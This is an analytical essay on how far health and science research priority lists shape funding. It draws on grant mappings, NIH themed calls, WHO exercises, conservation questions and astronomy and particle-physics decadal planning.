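In open funding, a list can influence the decision only through the people who write and judge proposals. The charities that Staley and colleagues studied treated a listed priority as one of several criteria. A panel that judges mainly on scientific quality can fund a strong proposal on an unlisted question ahead of a weaker one on the top priority, and it may be right to do so.

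Themed calls avoid some of these problems. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, each themed call, known as a request for applications, has its own review panel. In *The Elasticity of Science*, an economic study of these requests, Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, on why his institute used them. His reasons included supporting risky science that might do badly in ordinary peer review and opening up neglected fields.

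Researchers can use a list without changing their plans. Staley and colleagues heard that applicants cited a Top 10 to strengthen the case for studies they already intended to do. They heard of nobody who had changed plans to take up a priority, or dropped an interest because it wasn't listed. But only three interviewees were researchers using a list they had not helped to make, so researchers who changed their plans may well exist. Some researchers said that a listed priority gave them the confidence to keep applying. If they would otherwise have given up, the list had an effect even though they had thought of the study first.

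Several interviewees worried that applicants could game the system by stretching a broad priority to cover a favourite project. Some charities assumed that patients on the review panel would notice, but they weren't sure how reviewers checked these claims. Some also asked applicants to tick a box if their project addressed a priority, and counted the ticks to assess the partnership's impact. This count measures how well projects match the priorities, and using it rewards applicants for claiming a match.

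Other partnerships tracked funded projects. The one on mild to moderate hearing loss identified nine that addressed its priorities, including studentships, fellowships and a feasibility study. These may be a large change for a small field, or they may have been funded even without the partnership.

*More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019), the longer report on the same interviews, concludes that funders, like applicants, may use the priorities to endorse what they already planned. Crowe helped to set up the Alliance and Staley has worked on several partnerships, so neither had an obvious reason to play down the Alliance's influence.

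### Strategies and politics

A list that shapes a funder's strategy can influence many grants at once, but this is also the route on which its influence is hardest to trace. *An analysis of the strategic plan development processes of major public organisations* (Morciano, Errico and colleagues, 2020) examined the published plans of 11 public funders of health research in nine rich countries. Most of the funders were legally required to produce a multi-year plan. Senior officials usually wrote it with advice from scientists and government representatives, and members of the public seldom took part. Some funders also had to follow a national research strategy.

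Only one of the 11 described how it set its health research priorities. It was fairly easy to find out who had been involved, but much harder to learn what information they had used or how they had chosen between priorities. A group that finds its question in a new strategy often can't tell whether the question is there because of its list.

Politicians can influence funding calls more directly. American patient groups lobby Congress, which often requests research on particular diseases in its annual spending bills. Myers cites Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, who found that these diseases often reappear in NIH's themed calls. NIH staff told Myers that members of Congress and their aides also telephoned and visited. Even so, NIH's themed calls rarely cover only one disease. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call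 on dangerous pathogens.

Staff told Myers that they also used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which NIH had no active grants. A priority list could help them find such gaps. However, a well-organised patient group may have more influence on funding by appealing to Congress than by running a survey and a workshop.

### What funders said they would pay for

In March 2009, the World Health Organization tried to find out which priorities from its five exercises on the causes of child deaths appealed to funders. It invited 40 representatives to Geneva from funding bodies that included the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and several health ministries. Sixteen took part, on condition of anonymity and without committing their organisations to anything.

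The first part of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* describes an exercise in which the organisers presented participants with the top ten priorities for each cause, 50 in all. These were roughly the best-scoring 5% of the ideas. Participants ranked the priorities in each set of ten by how likely their own organisation was to fund them, with 1 as the most likely. They also divided a hypothetical $100 among the ten, so an equal split would give each priority $10.

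The average sum ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, and the average rank from 3.7 to 7.2. Four priorities stood out:

- how well community health workers assess, treat and refer children with acute respiratory infections
- what prevents the proper use of oral rehydration therapy, a treatment for diarrhoea
- how to promote home practices such as breastfeeding and handwashing, and at what cost
- whether routine home visits to newborns are feasible and effective, and at what cost

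All four are about getting known forms of care to more families. The participants could choose only from lists that already favoured research on health systems, so their choices don't show that funders care less about new drugs or vaccines.

The average ranks are weak evidence for the organisers' conclusion that the priorities differed greatly in their appeal to funders, because the averages spanned a range barely wider than random ranking would typically produce. If all 16 participants had ranked each set of ten at random, each rank would have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the average of 16 ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.72. The lowest and highest of 50 such averages would typically be about 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, at roughly 3.9 and 7.1.

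The participants may have had strong preferences, but they can't have shared them much, or the averages would have been further apart. The dollar amounts are harder to judge, since chance can produce large differences if each person puts most of the money on two or three items. The organisers noted that the ranks and the dollars broadly agreed, but the same 16 people supplied both.

In the second day's discussion, participants agreed that researchers tended to value the five standard CHNRI criteria. Funders also wanted ideas to be clear, specific and novel, and to offer value for money. They cared about whether the research group was internationally competitive, whether the subject connected with wider social issues, and whether the work complemented what they had already funded. Among funders, ministries and international organisations seemed more interested in whether a country could afford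 the resulting treatment and had the researchers to do the work, while industrial funders might want patents.

Some funding preferences depend on the applicant or the funder, so a list of questions can't account for them. A list-maker doesn't know which group will apply, and the same study might fill a gap in one funder's portfolio and duplicate work in another's. Adding "attractiveness to funders" to the CHNRI criteria, as the method's developers later proposed, would give each question a single score for something that varies between funders. Asking particular funders what they want before the exercise begins would probably be more useful.

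### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

A themed call can be well written and properly funded and still attract only people already doing similar work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to topics further from their own. He studied NIH calls that set aside money for a fairly narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. A typical call offered $2–3 million.

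Myers matched each call with about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which produced 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. In only about one pair in 1,800 did the scientist apply. He then measured how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier papers, with a formula that the US National Library of Medicine uses to suggest related articles. For two documents, a and b:

Similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of topic j in a × weight of topic j in b)

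Weight of topic j in a document = λ × √(1/f)

Here, f is how often the topic appears in all documents, and λ depends on how many times it appears in this one. Two documents score highly if topics that are rare elsewhere appear often in both.

Myers could then compare how strongly similarity and money affected the decision to apply. He had to allow for competition, because larger sums attract rivals, which makes a call less appealing. In one version of his model, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) increased the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with only 4.1 in 10,000 for a one-standard-deviation increase in money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of similarity was about 100 times larger for scientists in the top 1% of similarity than for those at the 80th percentile.

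Myers's central estimate is that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work, which is a small move. In his example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. By this estimate, the virologist would need four times the expected funding to choose the second project over the first.

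An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in the economics blog post *The elasticity of science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), put the price of getting scientists to change their work at an extra $1 million a year. In a plain-language summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that scientists would expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than NIH set aside for an entire typical call.

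A funder may not have to pay every applicant $4 million. Myers notes that changes of 30% are common in his data, so scientists often make them for less, perhaps because they are curious or their old subject no longer yields much. A funder also needs to persuade only enough good scientists, not the typical one. His estimates come from biomedical research, where one piece of equipment can cost more than $100,000 and training is highly specialised, so moving between topics may be cheaper in other fields.

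Winning a targeted grant changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. This is better evidence that funding has an effect than a count of matching projects, because the losers show roughly what the winners would have done without the money. But it is evidence about calls with money attached, so it doesn't show that a list has the same effect if it never leads to such a call.

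Myers also concluded that more productive scientists pursued targeted grants, and that this might more than make up for the grants' extra cost. The evidence for an advantage is tentative, and the 2018 abstract had described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar. One test in his appendix used the average impact factor, a rough citation-based measure of prestige, of the journals in which applicants later published. Winning a targeted grant raised this average by about 16%, compared with 8% for an open grant, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. After he accounted for applicants' characteristics, the figures were 9% and 8%.

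That pattern fits his explanation that the advantage comes from who applies, but it also raises doubt about how much funders gain overall. If these productive scientists would otherwise have won open grants, a themed call moves talent to a new topic without adding any. The makers of a priority list may want exactly that, but it means losing whatever the scientists would have discovered in their old field.

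Scientists have good reason to be cautious about changing subject. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. The study analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Researchers who made large moves had more trouble getting published, were cited less and were less likely to write a paper in the most-cited 5%. Some may have moved because their careers were already going badly, so changing subject may not account for the whole difference. But a researcher who has to win another grant in a few years can't easily ignore the risk.

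Funders rarely pay scientists just to move into a new field. They expect a grant to produce findings and papers, even when the recipient first has to learn the field. When Myers wrote his summary in 2019, he knew of no grant intended simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

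## What happened to funding after separate exercises

Grant mapping is the most direct way to compare a priority list with funders' spending. Researchers collect funded projects, sort them under the items on the list, then count the projects and total the money for each item. Bish and colleagues, who mapped British research on children's cancer in a paper published in August 2026, note that few people have done this for James Lind Alliance lists.

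### Mapping children's cancer grants

The idea came from the funders' meeting that followed the children's cancer partnership. In a group exercise there, what funders thought they were funding largely matched what they thought someone should fund. Bish and colleagues wondered whether each funder assumed others were covering the remaining priorities or thought those priorities mattered less.

The team identified 66 organisations that had probably funded projects in the field. Three had searchable databases, and the team wrote to the other 63. Nineteen replied that they had funded nothing relevant, 17 declined or never answered, and 27 sent details of their grants. The resulting sample covers January 2020 to July 2025 and contains 452 studies from 30 funders, with a total value of about £113 million. The median grant was about £125,000. The team left out infrastructure grants, such as core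 funding for a research centre, and any project without an abstract.

One researcher read the abstracts and compared each study's aims with the 23 priorities. A study could address a priority as its main or secondary aim, and could count towards several priorities. A second researcher independently sorted a random fifth of the studies and agreed with the first researcher 88% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

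| Priority (shortened) | Studies with this as main aim | Studies with this as secondary aim | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective and kinder treatments | 289 | 76 | £94.2 million |
| 2. Why children develop cancer, and whether it is preventable | 63 | 10 | £16.6 million |
| 5. Why cancer comes back | 36 | 8 | £9.6 million |
| 12. Side effects of treatment | 15 | 1 | £5.3 million |
| 4. Faster diagnosis | 6 | 9 | £2.6 million |
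| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | 7 | 1 | £0.7 million |
| 6. A better experience of being in hospital | 0 | 0 | £0 |

Priority 6, which covers things like food, toys, internet access and visiting hours, was the one that children had ranked highest. Four others also received nothing:

- the move from children's to adult services
- the emotional wellbeing of staff
- the long-term effects of additional medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers
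- children's experience of Hickman lines, tubes that can stay in a vein for months

About three-quarters of the studies were pre-clinical, meaning work such as profiling tumour DNA or developing a drug before anyone tests it on patients. Only 8% were clinical trials.

Priority 1 accounts for 83% of the money and 81% of the studies. The imbalance is only slightly larger when measured by money, even though research on hospital food costs less than drug development.

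The mapping's most informative result is that it found no studies for these five priorities, even though the researchers sorted generously enough to place every study somewhere. Some relevant work may have taken place at the 17 funders that supplied no data, or in research centres whose core funding the team excluded. A hospital charity might also buy toys and better internet access without calling it research. Even so, it would take many missing projects to change the overall picture.

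### Why a perfect match proves little

The mapping's 100% match is due in large part to the broad wording of priority 1. It covers effective and kinder treatments for children with cancer, including cancer that has returned, and almost any laboratory study of a childhood tumour might eventually contribute to such a treatment. If the priority had covered only treatments with fewer long-term effects, the mapping could have separated laboratories working on gentler treatments from those looking for any treatment.

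The totals for each priority also count some money more than once. When a study addressed two priorities, Bish and colleagues credited its whole grant to both. Together, the totals come to about £140 million, £27 million more than the funders awarded. This double counting matters most for priorities that researchers usually treated as a secondary aim. Nine of the 15 studies on faster diagnosis had another main aim, so much of the £2.6 million credited to faster diagnosis probably paid for other work.

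The dates are a bigger obstacle to finding an effect. The organisers' journal article on the finished list appeared only in 2023, more than halfway through the period. Bish and colleagues give one total for all five and a half years, so a reader can't tell whether funders moved towards the list, moved away from it, or carried on as before.

### A design that could detect an effect

To detect an effect, researchers would need to count projects before and after a list came out, both on the listed questions and on comparable questions that missed the list. A change that affects the whole field, such as a rise in budgets, should then appear in both groups. Here is an invented example:

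| | Projects in the five years before | Projects in the five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Listed questions | 10 | 20 |
| Unlisted questions | 30 | 45 |

Projects on listed questions doubled, but projects on unlisted questions also grew by half. At that rate, the listed questions would have reached 15 projects without any help from the list, so the estimated effect is five projects:

Estimated effect = listed after − listed before × (unlisted after / unlisted before)

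= 20 − 10 × (45 / 30) = 5

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If a researcher assumed instead that both would have gained the same number of projects, the estimated effect would be minus five, because the listed questions gained 10 projects and the unlisted ones gained 15. Records from several earlier years would help the researcher judge which assumption fits the field better, and the researcher should choose before looking at the results.

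The best questions to compare with the listed priorities are probably those that narrowly missed the list. In a James Lind Alliance partnership, a question ranked twelfth at the workshop went through the same surveys and evidence check as one ranked ninth.

Organisers may also promote shortlisted questions that miss the Top 10. Hudson and colleagues report that the palliative care partnership publicised all 24 of its shortlisted questions because members with personal experience of the subject wanted funders to see those on pain and fair access to care, which had missed the Top 10. If funders respond to the whole shortlist, comparing the Top 10 with the other 14 questions will make the exercise's effect on funding look too small.

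The opposite error, overstating the effect, can occur if a funder drops a near miss to pay for a listed question. Moving five projects from near misses to listed questions widens the gap between the two groups by ten, although only five projects have changed subject.

The small number of studies would also make the results uncertain. Eleven of the children's cancer priorities had between one and nine studies each, so a single charity could double the count for one of them. Researchers would have to pool several priorities or lists. The people sorting the grants should also not know which were awarded after the list was published, since they could easily interpret a vague abstract in the list's favour.

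Bish and colleagues didn't use this design, and they describe no earlier mapping that did, though one may exist. They could divide their sample by award date, but the list covers every study, so there are no unlisted projects to compare. They could compare the Top 10 with the other 13 priorities, but the two groups are very uneven. Of the 466 times the team recorded a priority as a study's main aim, 423 were for the Top 10, and most of those were for priority 1.

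NIHR could run a much better test with its rolling call, which features only some of a Top 10 at a time. If it chose at random which priorities to feature first, the ones still waiting would be a fair comparison group. This would measure the effect of a call rather than of a list alone, but a call is one of the main things list-makers want.

### Palliative care before and after its first list

Palliative care comes closer than children's cancer to having a before-and-after record of funding. The field's first Top 10 appeared in 2015, and in 2017 Marie Curie, the end-of-life charity, published a mapping based on a national dataset of health research for 2014. The mapping therefore shows roughly what funders supported before the list appeared. According to Bish and colleagues, several priorities had little or no funding, including some on communication, information and support for families.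 In an updated mapping in 2023, every priority had received at least some British funding since 2015.

One would expect this result whether or not the list had an effect, because a count over several years will pick up projects on more subjects than a count for one year, even if funders' habits haven't changed. Palliative and end-of-life care also received only £6.47 million in 2022, or 0.23% of British spending on health research, so one or two grants could move a priority from no funding to some. Without figures for comparable unlisted questions, nobody can say how much of the change the list caused.

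Funding didn't follow the order of the list either. The top priority in 2015, how to provide care outside working hours, received £1.6 million across 11 grants. Bish and colleagues report that it ranked ninth of the top 11 priorities for direct funding. When the partnership repeated the exercise, the subject was ninth on the new list.

In 2023, the team that produced the new list looked for systematic reviews on all 83 questions from the original exercise. They found 464, but none fully answered a question, and only 20 of the questions had even a partial answer. This doesn't show that the grants failed, because reviews appear years after the grants that pay for the underlying studies. Some questions are also very broad. When a question asks for the best way to provide some kind of care, it's easy to match a project to it but hard to imagine a review that would settle it.

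The match between funding and priorities also depends on which version of a list researchers use. In the second survey for the new palliative care list, respondents overall ranked adequate pain relief first, but the workshop ranked it 22nd out of 24. Heavy spending on pain research would therefore match the survey's top priority but none of the workshop's Top 10.

### Other comparisons of lists and spending

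Two more comparisons in Britain had similar results. One, published in 2025, examined published studies rather than grants for myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Bish and colleagues group it with the palliative care mappings, which found some match but only limited evidence that current research reflected the priorities. In type 1 diabetes, Kate Boddy and colleagues compared funded studies with questions from patients and families and found no funding for research on the psychological and social effects of living with the disease.

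Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023), in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, compared priorities with funding on a larger scale. They sorted 636 priorities from 63 James Lind Alliance partnerships using the classification that British funders apply to their own grants. About 43% of the priorities concerned the management of diseases and conditions, 32% the evaluation of treatments, and 19% health and social care services. They then compared the British priorities with British spending over a similar period and found that some of the most common kinds of priority received relatively little money.

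They take this as a sign that the partnerships focus on unmet needs. That is plausible, because the Alliance's procedure is designed to find questions that research hasn't answered. A low match when a list is first published may show that its makers found real gaps, and it is evidence against the list's influence only if it lasts.

A subject's share of the money needn't equal its share of the priorities, because a laboratory programme can cost far more than a study of how nurses explain a diagnosis. The ideal match between funded research and the priorities is also below 100%, because patients and clinicians seldom propose basic science, which a funder may still want to support.

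### Ten years of conservation's 100 questions

In 2008, a group of conservation scientists and practitioners met to choose 100 questions whose answers would do most for the world's biodiversity. William Sutherland and colleagues published the list the following year. Almost a decade later, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, was the first published attempt to check progress on the list. It gave each question separate scores for relevance and effort.

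To measure relevance, the team sent a questionnaire to conservation scientists and practitioners around the world. Each of the 222 respondents scored ten randomly assigned questions from 1 to 10 on how much an answer would help biodiversity, so each question had about 22 scores. The team gave more weight to scores from people who knew the subject, though this made almost no difference to the results.

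To measure research effort, the team searched for review articles published since 2009, reasoning that a review appears once a subject has enough studies to summarise. Their keywords returned 23,611 reviews. They read the titles and abstracts of 6,934, judged 2,142 relevant to a question, and estimated that the average question had 53 reviews. Counting reviews instead of all research articles probably made little difference, because the two counts had a correlation of 0.97 in this literature. But a count of articles doesn't show who paid for the research or how much it cost.

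The correlation between relevance and effort was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in relevance therefore account for about 8% of the variation in effort (0.29 squared). Jucker and colleagues also identified 21 knowledge gaps, meaning questions in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. If relevance and effort were unrelated, 25 out of 100 questions would be expected to meet that definition, so researchers had left only slightly fewer gaps than chance would produce.

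Many of the gaps concerned freshwater habitats, how society influences the way people treat nature, and whether conservation measures work. Questions on climate change tended to score high on both relevance and effort.

Even the weak relationship may not mean that researchers studied the subjects where need was greatest. Respondents gave higher relevance scores to subjects they knew well, and people are likely to know a subject that many of their colleagues study. Research effort might therefore have increased the relevance scores. Jucker and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out.

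Their check also can't show whether the list had an effect, because they didn't measure effort before 2009 and had no unlisted questions to compare with the 100 on the list. It does show that appearing on a well-known list didn't guarantee attention.

The team looked for the list's influence in citations too. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited it:

- 104 to support a general statement about the importance of conserving biodiversity
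- 70 to justify research on a subject from the list
- 32 while drawing up priority lists of their own
- 5 to point out something that the list should have included

The 70 papers are the most promising sign of influence, but researchers also cite lists to support studies they have already chosen, as applicants to British charities did. The 32 papers are clearer evidence that the list changed what people did, but the change was limited to writing more lists.

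### The World Health Organization's 2,145 priorities

Almost any funded project will match a priority on a long enough list. In *An analysis of research priority-setting at the World Health Organization*, Terry, Charles and colleagues (2018) searched the official documents that WHO headquarters published between 2002 and 2017. They found a total of 2,145 research priorities in 116 of these documents, covering 73 diseases and other health topics. There were 252 priorities for HIV and 239 for tuberculosis.

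Some priorities are much more specific than others. One is for live rabies vaccines that work better in raccoons, mongooses and skunks and are safe for other species. Another is for new drugs against trematodes, a group of parasitic worms. A funder could easily check whether it had paid for the rabies research, but the trematode priority would be harder to check because many laboratories could claim to be working on it.

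Terry and colleagues sorted the priorities by type of research rather than matching them to grants. The largest group, 43%, concerned implementation, or how to get known treatments and policies into use. Only 10 of the 116 documents included any cost estimate. Without an estimate, a funder can't tell how many priorities its budget would cover or what it would have to give up to fund the most important ones.

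Some funders find such lists off-putting. For *How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?* (2019), Khan, Rahman-Shepherd and colleagues interviewed 24 people involved in tuberculosis research and control, five of them from funding bodies. One funder's employee complained that the World Health Organization's lists seemed to make everything a priority and might do more harm than good in attracting money. Another was willing to discuss a project that cost $25 million or $100 million, but could do nothing with an agenda that cost billions.

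The interviewees also recognised that the lists get so long because leaving a subject out means telling the people who work on it, or suffer from it, that it matters less. That is awkward for an international organisation with no research budget to divide, since it would take the blame without saving any money.

### Little follow-up in poorer countries

In *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?*, McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor (2014) of the Kirby Institute reviewed 91 exercises. For 71 of them (78%), the published reports contained no evidence of implementation or follow-up. The number of priorities ranged from 5 to 588, with a median of 29, and almost half the exercises didn't rank them. Funders took part in only 16% of the exercises.

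The 78% figure probably overstates the neglect. Organisers tend to publish soon after they finish, when there is little to follow up, and McGregor and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2014, found more exercises from 2013 than from any earlier year. Some groups may have pursued their priorities later without writing about it. Still, if an exercise includes no funders and publishes no plan, its success depends on who happens to read the report.

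Follow-up can be poor in rich countries too. Tan and colleagues describe a review of exercises in high-income countries, many of which didn't report any follow-up. But researchers in rich countries usually have a national funder they can approach, while in many poor countries most of the money comes from abroad.

Zambia's health ministry, research bodies and other organisations have run up to six priority-setting exercises since 1998. In *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries*, Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata (2018) analysed interviews from 2015 and 2016 with 28 people who had taken part in these exercises or knew about them. Most worked for the government or a university, and four represented donors.

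Twenty-four of the 28 interviewees felt strongly that outside priorities, which came with research money, displaced Zambia's own. One said that the country had been "beggars for so many years" that donors pushed it in different directions. Some researchers had turned down funded projects that they thought unsuitable for Zambia. Interviewees proposed that donors pay into a common "basket" that the country could spend on its own priorities. Ghana had a similar arrangement on a small scale in its joint research programme with the Dutch.

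Besides the donors' money, there were obstacles within Zambia. Several interviewees described the country's own research effort as fragmented, with different ministries and groups pursuing separate plans. The government's research budget was small, and officials sometimes took back money for emergencies. Ten interviewees said that the priorities hadn't spread far beyond the people who set them. One university researcher had heard that the ministry held an exercise but never learned the result.

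These are opinions that nobody seems to have checked against grant records. Kapiriri and colleagues found no systematic follow-up of any of the exercises. Such a check might also have overstated the exercises' influence. One interviewee said that, with so little money, Zambians tended to move towards what their foreign partners considered important. If the people making a list choose subjects they expect donors to support, donors' grants will match the list even if the donors haven't changed what they fund.

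Donors would find it even easier to match their projects to the list that Zambia's National Health Research Authority produced in 2018, after the interviews. Its categories add up to 294 priorities, and 126 of these concern HIV or malaria, so a donor with a programme on either disease could probably find its project there.

### What the organisers say in reply

People who run priority-setting exercises can fairly argue that a list with no funding attached shouldn't be expected to shift a nation's research spending. According to Crocker, Ogden and Moore, research organisations often start partnerships to guide their own work, and funders often do so to guide their strategy. A partnership may therefore achieve its purpose if it helps one charity make better choices.

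Grant mapping could easily miss a small grant prompted by an exercise. Suppose a small charity reads the children's cancer list and spends £200,000 on the first study of the priority children cared about most, how to improve their time in hospital. That would be 0.2% of the money in the sample and wouldn't change the match, which is already 100%.

Small funders can also afford to address some neglected priorities. Bish and colleagues found just two studies on what helps or hinders physical activity in children with cancer, which together cost about £100,000. A small charity could double the research on that question, while the same money would add only about 0.1% to the £94.2 million for new treatments.

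Some exercises lead to useful work that does not appear in counts of funded projects. One of Zambia's research agendas led to a series of workshops on writing proposals, collecting and analysing data, and reporting the results. *Setting Regional Priorities for Palliative and End-of-Life Care Research Using a Delphi* describes an online meeting after the exercise, where health professionals, researchers and people with personal experience worked out questions for a grant on integrated care. The organisers credit the meeting with three potential studies and grant applications. Organisers have an interest in reporting such benefits, and applications may be rejected, but a list of priorities is unlikely to influence research unless somebody turns it into proposals.

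Another complaint is that there are too many small lists. A funder that covers all diseases can't be expected to read more than a hundred Top 10s and work out what they have in common. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) identified common themes among 515 priorities from 51 British partnerships that published between 2016 and 2020. A theme qualified if it included priorities from at least three partnerships and spanned at least two broad areas of health, or concerned health in general.

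A free interactive document for funders, researchers and patients groups the partnerships' priorities into 89 themes. Some of these themes would be hard to notice in the separate lists. For instance, six partnerships had a priority on managing fatigue, ten had one on using diet to manage a condition, and fourteen wanted research on shortening the time to diagnosis. A funder could open a single call for research on fatigue across several diseases, as charities had already done for incontinence.

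Merging lists loses detail, because the themes are broader than the priorities they contain. The theme on evaluating treatments includes 210 of the 515 priorities, from 48 of the 51 partnerships, and gives a funder very little guidance. Crocker and colleagues include the original priorities in the document, so a reader can find the specific question. Without them, a merged list would have the same weakness as the broadest children's cancer priority.

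Their experience also suggests some caution about grant mapping. Even after training, pairs of coders found it hard to agree on how to classify priorities, and the team brought in another member to settle disagreements. The standard classification had no good place for several subjects that patients raised, such as shared decision-making and health inequalities, so anyone who uses it to compare priorities with spending may overlook some of what patients asked for.

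It is too early to say whether the merged themes will influence funding, since the document came out only in April 2023. *Changing the trajectories of mental health difficulties in Norfolk and Suffolk*, the protocol for a project in the east of England, describes one planned use. The team intends to check whether the mental health themes are relevant to people in rural and deprived areas. This gives them a starting point, but the result will be another priority list.

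Bish and colleagues suggest repeating the children's cancer mapping about every five years and setting up shared databases of funded projects, like those funders set up for COVID-19 research during the pandemic. The first mapping would serve as a baseline, and a second would show whether any of the five unfunded priorities had since received funding.

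## Priority lists written for a single budget

American astronomers can find out what happened to their priorities by looking at a few federal agencies. NASA pays for nearly all large American space telescopes, the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of ground-based astronomy, and the Department of Energy shares the cost of some projects. These agencies also commission the decadal survey, so the committee that writes it knows whose budgets it is planning for. Congress sets those budgets each year after the White House proposes its own figures.

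Decadal surveys also rank things to build, such as telescopes, so it is easier to check whether their recommendations were followed than with a list of research questions. People can disagree, for example, about whether a grant addresses children's experience of being in hospital.

### How astronomers draw up a ten-year plan

The latest survey, Astro2020, covers the 2020s. SpaceNews reported that astronomers contributed hundreds of white papers (short documents arguing for a question or project) and spoke at town hall meetings. Science panels then chose the most compelling questions, while programme panels assessed the telescopes and missions that might answer them.

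A steering committee made the final choices. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), it named three areas that justified large new projects: how galaxies grow, how the universe changes over short periods, and which planets might support life. It then combined the panels' reports with the agencies' budget guidance to produce one programme.

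Before the committee ranked the largest projects, the Aerospace Corporation, a contractor, examined their costs and technical risks. It evaluated every large NSF construction project that the panels were seriously interested in, and some version of every flagship NASA concept, according to the National Academies' *Independent Technical, Risk, and Cost Evaluation*. A 2008 law requires this step, according to slides from the National Academies. Earlier surveys had shown the need for it; the 2000 survey estimated the James Webb Space Telescope's cost at about $1 billion, and it eventually cost about $10 billion.

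An outside cost estimate is still a guess, because nobody has designed the mission in detail. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), the planetary scientists' survey, describes a 2015 review of these evaluations, which found that the details behind an estimate didn't necessarily reflect how an agency would carry out the mission. Evaluators therefore began to put more weight on whether the technology was ready and less on the exact price.

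The committee also has to work out when the bills will arrive. For the 2010 survey, it spread each project's cost over the decade, assumed inflation of 3% a year, and compared the total with what the agencies might have available, according to the National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010). For work due t years from now:

Cost in year t = cost at today's prices × 1.03ᵗ

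Suppose a telescope will need work eight years from now that would cost $300 million at today's prices. With 3 percent annual inflation, the work will cost 300 × 1.03⁸, or about $380 million. If the agency expects to have only $350 million free that year, the committee has to delay the telescope, build it more slowly or give up something else.

About halfway through the decade, another National Academies committee reviews progress. The 2016 committee warned that the 2010 survey's top space project, now called the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, was becoming expensive enough to threaten the rest of the plan. It advised NASA to get an independent assessment and shrink the project if necessary. NASA did both, simplifying the design to bring the estimate back to $3.2 billion.

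Congress also does some checking between reviews. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a requirement that agencies immediately report any cost overrun above 10%. It also directs the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, to report twice a year on large NASA projects and NSF construction.

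### How particle physicists plan within a stated budget

Particle physicists have a similar process, but the government gives them budget figures to work within. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) advises the Department of Energy and NSF. The panel that reported in 2023 had to write a ten-year plan for two budget scenarios. It drew on a long planning exercise by the whole field (P5, 2023).

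Bose (2024) set out the scenarios for the Department of Energy's share in a talk on the plan. In the baseline, funding would rise to the level in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act and then grow by 3% a year, which the panel expected to match inflation. In the less favourable scenario, funding would grow by only 2% a year, with no initial rise. Even if both budgets started at the same level, the second would be about 9% smaller after ten years, because (1.02 / 1.03)¹⁰ is about 0.91.

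The proposals would have cost far more than either budget scenario allowed, according to slides from P5 (2024), so a subcommittee examined their costs, risks and schedules. According to P5's *Budgetary Considerations*, any project above $250 million had to be unique and world-leading, with the potential for a discovery that would change the field.

These limits make a plan more credible to its funders, but they don't help if the budget falls outside the expected range. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 14%, according to EarthSky. For fiscal 2027 it proposed a 15% cut, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). These figures cover the whole office, not just particle physics, but both of P5's scenarios had assumed that funding would grow.

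### What happened to the top recommendations

The table shows what happened to some of the largest projects that the two astronomy surveys and P5 recommended. The estimates are not all in the same year's prices.

| Project | Rank when recommended | Early estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Space Telescope | First large space project, 2010 survey | $1.6 billion | Launched in August 2026; cost about $4 billion |
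| Rubin Observatory | First large ground project, 2010 survey | $465 million | Complete; cost roughly $800 million |
| LISA, a gravitational-wave detector in space | Third large space project, 2010 survey | $2.4 billion, with $1.5 billion from the US | Europe leads it; the US contribution is in dispute |
| International X-ray Observatory | Fourth large space project, 2010 survey | $5 billion, with $3.1 billion from the US | Abandoned; Europe is planning a successor, Athena |
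| DUNE, a neutrino experiment | Top large US-based project, P5 2014 | About $1.5 billion (in 2015) | Under construction; estimate above $3 billion |
| Habitable Worlds Observatory | First large space project, 2020 survey | $11 billion | Developing the technology |
| Two giant ground telescopes | First large ground project, 2020 survey | $1.6 billion from NSF | One in final design; no NSF construction money for either |
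| CMB-S4, an array of microwave telescopes | First new project, P5 2023; also in the 2020 survey | About $660 million | NSF and the Department of Energy cancelled it |

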